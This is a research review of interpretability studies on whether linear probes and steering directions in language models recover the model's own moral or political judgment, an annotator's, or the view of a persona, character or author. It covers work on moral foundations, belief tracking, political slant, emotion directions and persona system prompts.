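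In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chat models. They ran ETHICS scenarios through the models without the labels and again looked for the main direction of variation. Some human judgment remains even without the labels, because crowd workers wrote the everyday scenarios to contrast right with wrong. The main direction found in such a set will probably reflect the workers' own distinction.

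Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for well-being in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They checked how well each direction ranked scenarios, whether adding it changed the text the model wrote, and whether removing it made the ranking worse. Logistic regression ranked scenarios best, but its direction hardly affected the model's behaviour. The difference of class means did best overall.

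Zou and colleagues nonetheless recommended their morality directions for monitoring a model's "internal judgments", though one of their examples is a reason for caution. In a version of Vicuna-33B without the usual safety training, the immorality reading rose when the model considered threatening children with a gun, but it also rose on the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts. The model could have learned that association directly from what people write.

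### Moral geometry in newer models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven pretrained models and the instruction-tuned version of each, which is trained further to follow requests as a chat model. They expanded the psychologists' vignettes to about 200 per foundation using GPT-5-mini, and added a control set about breaking non-moral conventions. The direction for each foundation was the difference between the model's mean activations on that foundation's vignettes and on a contrast set. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

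All five directions separated the relevant posts from the baseline in all seven pretrained models. The separation, measured as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The smallest separations are weak. Yu and colleagues report only that every AUROC was above 0.55, and they picked the layer with the largest separation in each case. Instruction tuning changed these directions, which already existed in the pretrained models. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five separations shrank in Qwen2.5-7B.

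So the models represent moral concerns in a way that matches human labels. But someone who thinks burning a flag is harmless and someone who thinks it is a disgrace could both label it as a matter of loyalty, so we can't use these directions to determine which view is closer to the model's. Yu and colleagues also kept only posts with one high-confidence label, which excludes the posts that people found hard to classify.

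Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe of OLMo models for each of six moral foundations, using 32 pairs of moral and matched neutral sentences per foundation. Claude wrote the sentences from handwritten examples, so the annotator was largely another model. The average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The same procedure gave 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore share a component that the others lack, although Reblitz-Richardson allows that it might be emotional charge rather than morality.

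This component appears very early. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and fell slightly to 0.29 by step 36,000. This was before any Assistant training, so the component must come from learning to predict text. Moral psychologists predict that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, but care paired most consistently with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the geometry follows the statistics of the training text instead of these groups. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure the statistics of any training corpus. Its test for the predicted groups was also too weak to be conclusive, because six foundations split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10.

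These probes separate moral text from neutral text, so a model could have all six directions without favouring either side of any moral question. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a workshop paper on 13 open-weight models, comes closer to studying moral verdicts. It describes an "endorsement subspace", a small set of directions containing the moral information that the models use. Each of six moral systems, such as deontology (which judges by duties) and utilitarianism (which judges by consequences), has its own direction in this subspace. Yet researchers can replace one system's direction with another's when they intervene on the model, and how well this works depends on which system they target.

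The word "endorsement" doesn't specify who is endorsing. If the direction for what a deontologist approves of can replace the one for what a utilitarian approves of, the shared part may represent approval without representing who approves. The same subspace could then represent approval by the annotators, the narrator or the current persona. The paper also finds the subspace in pretrained models and reports that supervised fine-tuning on example replies reshapes it more than later preference learning does. In preference learning, raters typically choose between replies. If the subspace mainly tracked those raters' views, one would expect preference learning to reshape it more.

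### Moral framing that a model represents but doesn't use

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, and prepared versions of each that were sympathetic to the person who acted, condemning, or abstract. They gave these to Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning and asked whether the actions were justified. The verdict was the model's raw score (its logit) for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and the effect of framing was the difference between two versions of the same event:

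shift = (Yes − No, sympathetic version) − (Yes − No, condemning version)

They also trained a probe to tell the sympathetic versions from the condemning ones and measured the cosine between the framing direction and the direction that raises "Yes" over "No".

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the framing probe | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift in the verdict | +0.04 | +12.18 |
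| Cosine between framing and verdict, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A log-odds shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by almost 200,000, while a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. The pretrained model represents the framing nearly as clearly as the tuned one, but its answers hardly change.

Interventions on the tuned model confirmed that the framing information affects its verdicts. When Konrad and colleagues copied activations at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one, they recovered 89% of the difference in verdicts, and copying in the opposite direction recovered 52%. Ten attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, accounted for 59% of the shift, while ten random heads accounted for essentially none. Nine other instruction-tuned models also gave more favourable verdicts on the sympathetic versions.

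The evidence that the pretrained model makes no use of the framing is weaker. Konrad and colleagues report these interventions only for the tuned model, so the claim depends on the flat verdicts and the near-zero cosine. A pretrained model may just be bad at answering questions in this form. When Yu and colleagues steered models along their foundation directions, answers to a moral questionnaire changed in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. At least 33 of those 68 must have involved pretrained models. The two results are compatible, because steering shows that a model's answers can depend on a direction but doesn't show that an ordinary change in the story moves the activations far enough to change those answers.

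The experiment also shows why a readable direction shouldn't automatically count as the model's evaluation. The framing direction represents how somebody told the story. In the pretrained model, the verdict doesn't follow it, so on this evidence it isn't the model's "own evaluation" in the causal sense. Even in the tuned model, the direction differs from the verdict. In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the model judged the act more harshly in the sympathetic version, and in 15 of those the wrongdoer was telling the story. The framing probe's accuracy was 96.5% before rounding, or seven mistakes on 200 texts, so it must have classified both versions correctly in at least ten of the 17. In those dilemmas, anyone who took the probe for the model's judgment would be wrong about which version the model judged more harshly.

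The verdict may also depend on more than one direction. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier project that used 40 of these dilemmas, found that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap in verdicts. Konrad and colleagues removed four directions together at layer 20, which shrank the shift by 76%, while removing four random directions shrank it by at most 23%.

### What the annotator view predicts

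If a moral probe recovers a typical annotator's judgment, it should repeat the annotators' mistakes, match the majority where they disagree, and change when different people supply the ratings. None of these probing studies tested any of these predictions directly, though some of their results are relevant.

Testing the prediction about mistakes requires items that raters got wrong by their own standards. For example, a rater might skim a long Reddit post and miss that the narrator had permission to borrow the car. One could ask careful readers to correct such labels, then check whether the probe agrees with the original label or the corrected one. In a related result, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that probes for five ethical frameworks in six models depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.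 Learning these quirks of the dataset is different from predicting what raters would say.

Training on people's judgments can also produce mistakes that no rater would make. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, another early language model, to score pleasantness from the workers' rankings. The trained model scored winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. They retrained the whole model rather than fitting a probe, and newer models would surely do better. Still, the result shows that a system can fit annotators' labels without matching their judgments on new items.

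The few split votes left in moral datasets often go unused. For instance, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik excluded items without a usable majority when they calculated agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues did use their contentious Reddit posts, to test whether models trained on the everyday scenarios were less confident when readers disagreed. The three models distinguished contentious posts from clear ones with AUROCs between 56% and 69%, which is not far above chance and lower than a good predictor of how people vote should score.

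BERT's score for "eating meat" is the nearest thing to a test on a moral direction. The students were evenly divided, averaging 0.0, and the crowd workers averaged 0.8, meaning about 90% said yes. BERT's direction gave −0.6. Of 26 examples that Schramowski and colleagues print, this is the only one where the direction and either group fall on opposite sides of zero. The score doesn't match the majority in either group, but one item is very little evidence, and the researchers hadn't fitted the direction to either group's answers. BERT's top completions for "Eating meat is a … behaviour" included "dangerous", "healthy" and "prohibited", so the low score may reflect what people write about food and health more than any judgment about animals.

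Studies of models' answers, rather than of probes, show that models agree less with people on divisive texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human raters and found that agreement dropped sharply on such texts. Across four tasks and three models, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among the annotators was the strongest predictor of how well a model agreed with them. If two out of three raters call an act wrong, even a model that predicts the majority perfectly will agree with a randomly chosen rater only two-thirds of the time, so these findings are not evidence against the annotator view.

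Retraining a probe on labels from people with different views will probably change its readings whatever the model represents, because training fits the probe to the labels. A more informative test would keep the probe fixed and use items on which two groups of raters disagree. If the annotator view is right, the probe will match the group that labelled its training data. BERT's direction matched the students and the international crowd about equally well, but this doesn't test the prediction because neither group had supplied the verbs used to derive the direction.

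Results on models' answers suggest that "the typical annotator" may be too vague to predict much. The 2025 study of contentious topics found that annotators' demographics were not the main influence on how well models agreed with them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that their moral verdicts differed substantially between languages, but their reasoning only partly matched the norms of the corresponding communities. An earlier study, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), also found differences between languages, but these did not correspond well to cultural differences between people. A model's verdict can therefore change with the language without getting closer to what speakers of that language think. A defender of the annotator view would have to specify which annotators' judgment the probe recovers.

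### Agreement as a sign of shared values

A probe could also match human ratings because the model shares the raters' values. Two people who both condemn theft will agree about a burglary without either predicting the other's opinion. Developers train chat models to give answers that people approve of, so the default Assistant's forced-choice answers should usually be close to the typical rater's. A correlation of 0.79 or an accuracy of 99% is therefore equally consistent with a probe that recovers the Assistant's judgment and one that recovers the annotators'.

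The results from early pretraining slightly favour the annotator view, since the moral directions existed before there was an Assistant whose judgment they could represent. But the Gemma experiment suggests that instruction tuning can put existing information to a new use. A direction that first represented what people condemn could still do so after becoming part of how a chat model reaches its own verdicts.

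Researchers could test the two views by training one probe on annotators' labels and another on the model's own forced choices, which some experiments already use as labels, and then comparing the probes on items where the annotators and the model disagree. If both probes matched the annotators on those items, the annotator view would hold even for a probe trained on the model's choices. If both matched the model, the annotators' labels would have served only to find the model's own judgment.

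## Directions that represent another speaker's or author's view

A language model continuing a story has to keep track of several people, as with Linda and David. If it also tracks their moral views, its activations may contain several verdicts on the same act, and a probe could recover the wrong person's, much as some methods recovered Alice's opinion of a film. But if the model represents these verdicts separately, a researcher could also train a probe to recover a particular person's. The best evidence on whether models do this comes from studies of belief, political slant and emotion.

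### One sentence, three readings

An imaginary novel might contain the line "Like any sensible wife, Clara read her husband's letters before he did, and she hated herself for it." The author presents reading the letters as acceptable, since sensible wives do it, but Clara thinks it is wrong. If a user pastes the line into a chat and asks whether Clara behaved badly, the answer comes from a persona. The default Assistant would probably object to the breach of privacy, while a persona who thinks married people should have no secrets would not.

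"The author" here means the one a reader infers from the text. A reader who takes "sensible" as sarcasm will infer an author who disapproves, whatever the real novelist thought. In a Reddit post about the writer's own behaviour, the author and the main character are the same person, so such posts are little help in telling these two readings apart. Third-person fiction lets a researcher change one view and keep the other:

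| | Clara approves | Clara disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| The author approves | Like any sensible wife, Clara read the letters, and she slept soundly. | Like any sensible wife, Clara read the letters, and she hated herself for it. |
| The author disapproves | With her usual lack of decency, Clara read the letters, and she slept soundly. | With her usual lack of decency, Clara read the letters, and she hated herself for it. |

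A probe that always read the author's view would match Clara's view in two of these four sentences, which is no better than guessing. A real test would need many different wordings, because otherwise the probe might just detect the word "sensible".

### A character's belief and an all-knowing observer's

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used this two-by-two design for factual beliefs. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement to each version, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. They labelled each statement twice, for whether Noor believes it and for whether an all-knowing observer would. The two labels conflict only when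 Noor misses the swap, so half the items are disagreement items.

They trained a separate logistic regression probe on the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, read at the last token. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's belief accurately. Most did no better than guessing on the character's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. For some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of labels. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, a 2025 study of models that process images and text, also found heads that represent both perspectives.

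So the model does keep the two beliefs apart, but the character's is easier to miss. Steering suggests that this affects its answers. Zhu and colleagues asked models what characters believed and added a direction for "the character believes this and the observer doesn't":

| Model | Correct when the character's belief is true | Correct when it is false | Correct in both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
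| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering improved Mistral's performance on the task. DeepSeek's result in the last column hardly changed, so steering may only have made it give the false-belief answer more often, regardless of what the character had seen. Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone made little difference in either model.

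Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's belief as the model's own, the "self" in the paper's title, because the model has read the whole story. But the observer's label only records what is true in the story. As with the quirky models, the experiment separates a character's answer from the facts but doesn't show whose belief about those facts the probe recovers.

### Political slant follows the view being reported

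Zhu and colleagues found different directions for the character and the observer. A model could also represent many people's views along one direction, with the context determining whose view a reading reflects. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found something like this for American politics.

Researchers prompted three chat models to write a statement by each of 552 national politicians, nearly all members of Congress. Each prompt ended with words such as "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that", and they recorded the output of every attention head at that point. They then trained linear probes on these outputs to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians left out of the training,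 the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores in each model, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were randomly shuffled.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the probes had only picked up scores that the models had memorised for famous names. They applied the probes unchanged to 400 news outlets, using prompts of the form "Fox News reported that", and compared the predictions with slant ratings from politically balanced panels. The average prediction of the best 32 heads had a rank correlation with those ratings of 0.80 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.76 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.72 in Vicuna-7b. The same direction therefore predicts the political leaning of both politicians and news outlets, and the name in the prompt determines where the reading falls on it.

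Kim and colleagues also had the models write essays and applied the probes to every token. In an essay Mistral wrote on immigration, the readings were liberal where the text described the benefits that supporters claim and conservative where it described the problems that opponents fear. The Assistant wrote the whole essay and its own view stayed the same, so the probe was following the view being reported. This doesn't fit well with Kim and colleagues' description of their probes as a way to monitor the stance a model "implicitly" adopts.

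Another of Mistral's essays, on abortion, sets out both sides and later states in its own voice that the right to choose is a fundamental human right. A liberal reading on that statement would reflect the essay's position, but the same reading on an earlier sentence would reflect the position of the campaigners described there, and we can only tell which by reading the text. These essays are illustrations, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

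Steering along the direction also affected what the models wrote in the first person. Kim and colleagues steered the models as they continued sentences such as "Regarding immigration, I believe that". When they steered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the essay was 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. In the causal sense of "own evaluation", the direction would count as representing the model's own view, even though the researchers found it by asking the model to speak for other people.

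### Emotion directions belong to whoever is speaking

The most detailed work on how a model tells speakers apart concerns emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, derived a direction for each emotion from differences in mean activations, and removed some unrelated variation.

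To test whose emotions a model's emotion directions represent in a conversation, researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. They then derived directions for each speaker's emotion, separately on the human's turns and on the Assistant's turns. If the model had directions specific to the Assistant's emotions, those derived from the human's turns should resemble those derived from the Assistant's turns.

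Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion directions specific to the Assistant, although they can't rule them out. The direction for the Assistant's anger on its own turns closely resembled the one for the human's anger on the human's turns. The emotions of whoever was not speaking also shared a set of directions, which were nearly at right angles to those for the current speaker's emotions. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names.

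Across eight prompts where the user's emotion and a fitting reply differed, emotion readings just before the Assistant's reply correlated at only 0.11 with those at the end of the user's message. If moral judgments work the same way, a probe trained on the Assistant's verdicts would recover the user's verdict when applied to the user's turn. The Assistant's verdict would still be readable, but only at other tokens.

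The directions for the other speaker's emotions seem to mix those emotions with a reaction to them. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a bare greeting and steered it along directions for "afraid". It wrote as though it were frightened when they used the current speaker's direction, but reassured the user when they used the other speaker's. The other speaker's direction for "angry" was closest to the current speaker's directions for "sorry" and "guilty", with cosine similarities of about 0.35. A probe for the user's moral view could likewise pick up some of the Assistant's agreement with that view or objection to it.

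The reading on a person's words can also differ from what that person feels. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. They interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. It could also be a prediction of how an informed reader would react, or preparation for the Assistant's reply.

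The researchers looked for a direction that would reveal a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion was irrelevant to the next words. A probe trained for this did well on held-out dialogues. However, the passages of ordinary text that scored highest had little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that the probe had found a lasting emotional state. The model appears to retrieve a person's emotion when it is relevant to the next words. In text about two people with different emotions, for example, the reading for "calm" rose again when the word "her" referred back to a calm friend. A moral probe applied at an arbitrary token may therefore miss a view that the model could retrieve a sentence later.

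These directions affect the Assistant's choices even though they don't belong to it. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between two activities at a time and ranked all 64 using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

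### What a pretrained model could be reporting

A model that has only been pre-trained has no default Assistant. Given only the line about Clara, it could represent the author's approval and Clara's shame, because both help predict the next sentence. It could also represent how readers usually react, since many posts in its training text come with comments. It represents a persona's answer only if the text sets up someone to answer.

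In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used a pretrained model, Gemma 2 27B, to repeat part of the Anthropic study. The main line of variation among the emotions again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and it correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation was already 0.48 before any layer had combined information from different tokens, so some of this structure comes from the words themselves. Hollowell did not test whether Gemma represents different speakers' emotions separately, but the result supports Sofroniew and colleagues' view that a model learns these directions from predicting text about people and later uses them for the Assistant.

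Pretrained models can also adopt a persona when a prompt supplies one. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, a 2026 study, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Base personas that supported or opposed a value. Across ten values, the model's answers were closest to the value under the supporting persona and furthest from it under the opposing one. The study measured the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether a fixed probe's reading would also change.

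The Assistant can be one of these personas. Sofroniew and colleagues asked a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from before post-training how it felt about being withdrawn from service. It replied that it was an AI assistant created by Anthropic, a character that had presumably appeared in its training text. A probe of a pretrained model could therefore recover the moral judgment of an AI assistant, but only as one character among many, not as the model's default.

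### Separate moral judgments are still an inference

None of these studies had several people judge the same act, and a search found no direct test of this with a moral probe. Kozlowski and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They changed the persona that answers but did not give the model several people's verdicts to distinguish.

The studies of belief, slant and emotion suggest different ways a model might separate one person's moral judgment from another's. It might use different directions for the character and the observer, as in Zhu and colleagues' stories, or a single direction that reflects different people's verdicts at different tokens, as with political slant. In the first case, a researcher has to find the right direction for the person of interest. In the second, there is only one direction to find, but it is hard to know whose view it reflects at a given token.

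Moral views may also be harder to separate than political ones. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave chat models statements written from 14 points of view, including utilitarianism, moral nihilism, conservatism and liberalism. In the last layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, they looked for the activations that best distinguished each point of view. The ethical views shared the most activations (17.6% of the layer's activations), while the political views had the most activations of their own (2.1% to 5.5%). Some of this may reflect the statements' topics, which also differed.

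A more direct test would use the sentences about Clara to train one probe on the author's verdicts and another on hers. If each probe matched the person it was trained on in new sentences where the two disagree, this would suggest that the model represents their judgments separately. A failure would be harder to interpret, partly because fiction may be a weak way to bring out such differences. In experiments with ethics and truth probes, stories changed the readings less than role-played conversations did.

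## One morality probe read under liberal and conservative instructions

A model can represent the views of an author or character without replying on their behalf, but a model given a persona has to answer as that persona. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether a moral probe recovers the persona's judgment. They trained probes on everyday actions with no persona in the prompt, then kept the probes fixed while the model responded as a liberal or a conservative. This is the most direct test of the question, because the probe and the actions stay the same and only one sentence of the prompt changes.

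### Everyday actions for training, political ones for testing

That sentence was the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. One version was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and another was "Respond as an American conservative Republican". The researchers compared these with an empty system prompt and, in part of the study, with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B. The other seven models were Llama 3.1 70B and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3. All eight are instruction-tuned.

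The everyday set contains 4,000 matched pairs of first-person actions, covering 20 topics. In one pair, the narrator either tells a supervisor truthfully that he is too sick to work or lies about it. The two versions share most of their wording, so a probe can't separate them by topic. GPT-5-mini wrote the actions, and AI agents revised and cross-checked them. The researchers set aside 200 pairs for testing.

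The contested set contains 300 first-person actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. These also come in pairs, with one action that liberals should endorse and an opposing one that conservatives should. A parallel experiment on truth used 9,192 plain statements based on Wikipedia articles and 360 contested claims on subjects such as election integrity and climate change.

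Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The learned linear probe is a logistic regression on the full list of activations. The feature probe uses only eight numbers from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features with few active at once. The word probe uses the model's representations of words the researchers picked, such as "virtuous", "fair", "wicked" and "unjust", and training sets only the weight of each word. Each word could count only towards its own side, good or bad. This guards against a probe that succeeds because of some accidental difference between the good and bad training sentences.

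All three classifiers read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies.

### The same probes give opposite verdicts

On the ordinary test actions, all three probes stayed close to 99% accurate under both personas. A conservative persona doesn't make the model represent lying to a supervisor as acceptable. (The one clear drop on ordinary items was in the truth experiment, where the feature probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.)

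The results for contested actions were very different. For actions that conservatives should endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative persona. Every probe's median therefore rose by at least 46 percentage points, from below 50% to above it. For actions that liberals should endorse, the conservative persona shifted the ratings towards "unacceptable". The liberal persona could hardly raise these ratings, because the probes already rated nearly all of the actions acceptable with no persona.

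Somebody who tested these probes only on ordinary actions, where liberals and conservatives agree, would have concluded that personas don't matter.

In the other models, the researchers used the linear and word probes. Across all eight models and both experiments, only one statistically significant difference went in the unexpected direction, from a truth probe in the smallest Gemma model. The gap between personas was near zero in the early layers and appeared 40% to 50% of the way through the network.

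One weakness is that GPT-5-mini decided which actions liberals and conservatives would endorse. Kozlowski and colleagues call these assignments hypotheses, and they had no survey to check them against. Random mistakes in the labels would shrink the gap between the personas, so they can't explain it. But the labels don't show what share of each group would endorse an action. In a May 2026 poll (Gallup, 2026), 60% of Democrats called changing one's gender morally acceptable and 31% called it wrong, while 5% of Republicans called it acceptable. Gay or lesbian relations were acceptable to 81% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans.

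Survey figures would also allow a stricter test than a list of actions labelled "liberal" and "conservative", which doesn't show how far the parties differ on each action. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a 55-point gap between the parties on abortion, whereas majorities in both parties accept gambling and divorce. If a persona's readings resembled real partisans' views, they should shift a lot on abortion and little on gambling.

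### How the reading moves while the probe stays fixed

Because w and b are fixed, any difference between the two personas' scores for an action comes from x, the activations at the end of the prompt:

score(conservative) − score(liberal) = w·[x(conservative) − x(liberal)]

Changing from the liberal to the conservative persona raised the scores for conservative actions and lowered them for liberal ones. The persona must therefore be changing how the model represents particular actions. If it only added a fixed vector d to the activations x for every text, every score would move by the same amount, w·d.

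To see what changes, the researchers put each of 9,493 common words into five short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at the last token. They built 33 axes, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad. The method comes from *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Kozlowski and Boutyline compared words' positions on such axes with survey ratings from 1,750 people in the United States. The correlation was above 0.3 on the weakest axis and above 0.8 on the strongest.

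In Llama 3.1 8B, the relation between the political axis and the moral one depended almost entirely on the persona:

| System prompt | Correlation, across words, between leaning "liberal" and leaning "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

When the model plays a conservative, words on the conservative side tend to be on the good side too, and when it plays a liberal, they tend to be on the bad side. If the same happens to a whole sentence about joining a union or buying a gun, the sentence's activations will cross the probe's boundary even though the probe hasn't changed.

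In the word analysis, the researchers rebuilt the axes under each prompt, so the direction for "good" may differ between personas as well as the words' positions. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a similar effect for traits such as assertiveness. Directions extracted under different personas differ, and so does how well they work as probes. The contested actions are cleaner evidence because the probe w was held constant for them.

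Instructions can affect truth probes too, even without a political persona. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that asking a model to evaluate correctness changes the geometry of truth directions and how well probes generalise. In other experiments, ethics and truth readings reversed during a conversation, but truth readings stayed stable in historical role-play.

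### A persona made of partisan text

The conservative persona probably comes from text by conservatives. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They trained separate versions on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens on each side. They built the same 33 axes in each version and calculated the cosine between each of the 528 pairs of axes. They then subtracted the conservative cosines from the liberal ones to get a profile of how the two kinds of text differ, which they could compare with a profile of the difference between a language model's two personas.

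The profiles correlated at 0.64 on average across the eight models. Profiles from different language models agreed more closely with one another, at 0.84. Both figures describe differences between the two sides, so they don't just reflect "kind" being close to "good" for everybody. The first figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose their word2vec settings after trying several.

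The largest changes involved the liberal–conservative axis. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" aligned with "us" and "good" (cosines of 0.52 and 0.39), and under the conservative persona both relations reversed (−0.48 and −0.47). Other changes were less symmetrical. "Collective" aligned with "strong" and "good" under the liberal persona but was nearly unrelated to them under the conservative persona, where "hard" aligned with "good" instead.

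News outlets, podcasts and fundraising emails are more partisan than most voters, and personas built from such text probably are too. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three newer models the profiles of real survey respondents, including their party. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated partisans attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other.

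Those profiles contained much more detail than the single sentence in the morality experiment, which gives the model little information beyond the stereotype. A reading of 97% "acceptable" under the conservative persona is therefore poor evidence about what conservatives think, though it is still good evidence about whether the probe follows the persona, even if that persona is a caricature.

The changed geometry also affects what the model writes. In the steering test, the researchers asked the model whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad", for example, while steering it along a different axis, such as soft–hard. For each of 1,056 combinations of axes, they measured how far steering changed the answer, averaged over 1,000 words. A persona's own geometry predicted these side effects best. For the conservative persona, the side effects had a correlation of 0.74 with its own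 geometry, 0.64 with the helpful assistant's and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. For the liberal persona, the correlations were 0.59 with its own geometry, 0.54 with the assistant's and 0.44 with the conservative persona's. Differences between the two personas' geometries also correlated with differences in their side effects, at 0.69.

This shows that the geometry affects one-word associations. The researchers didn't steer along the morality probes' own directions, so the test doesn't show whether those directions drive any moral choice, as the causal sense of "own evaluation" requires.

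### Whose judgment changed?

Each contested action has the same narrator under both system prompts, and he presumably judges what he did the same way. A probe should therefore give the same verdict under both personas if it reads the narrator's judgment, the judgment of one fixed group of annotators, or an evaluation of the model's own that persists across personas. The probe's verdicts shifted a lot between personas, which is evidence against all three possibilities, at least on political questions.

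The probe might instead read public opinion, with the instruction changing only which public the model had in mind. This is harder to rule out, though the truth experiment offers slight evidence against it. GPT-5-mini predicted that conservatives would endorse some claims that reject climate science, but Llama rarely affirmed such claims even when playing a conservative, and the truth probes classified many of the conservative claims as untrue under that persona. The probes therefore seem to follow the persona's actual answers more than the party stereotype. But climate claims are factual, and evidence about the climate might keep the probes' classifications from shifting with the persona, whereas there is no equivalent evidence for a moral judgment about gun ownership.

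The probe could also be detecting the reply the model is about to write. When a model is told to answer as a conservative, its activations at the last token of the prompt may already encode that it will approve of a gun purchase. Accuracy of 99% on everyday actions doesn't rule this out, because either persona would criticise a man who lies about being sick. The models are instruction-tuned, which makes this explanation more plausible, because *Decoded but Unused* found that moral framing lined up with Gemma's verdict only after instruction tuning.

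Preparation for the reply is probably only part of the explanation. When Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt their word axes from activations averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences between personas had nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.95) but were about half as large. The persona therefore affects how the model represents the text it is reading, as well as the point where it starts to answer. They report this check only for the word axes, not for the morality probes.

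The depth of the effect is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The gap between personas appears about halfway through the layers, whereas in the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, some probes recovered the upcoming output mainly in the later layers. Cintas and colleagues found large differences between points of view only in the final third of the layers, but they didn't ask the models to adopt any of those views.

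Kozlowski and colleagues' personas always say what they think, so the persona's judgment and its next reply agree on every item, and the probe could be tracking either one. A persona who conceals his opinion would separate the two explanations. A conservative working undercover in a liberal campaign office, for example, would give replies that differ from his own judgments.

### The reading with no persona

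With an empty system prompt, the probes rated nearly all the liberal actions acceptable. When the researchers asked Llama about the contested items, its answers also tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. They used a yes-or-no format and an open format, in which another model rated ten of Llama's replies to each item.

With no prompt, the model favoured liberal positions, so its default shouldn't be treated as a neutral baseline for the personas. But words that leaned liberal were no more likely to lean good, so the model didn't favour things associated with liberals in general, and its default isn't just a weaker version of the liberal persona.

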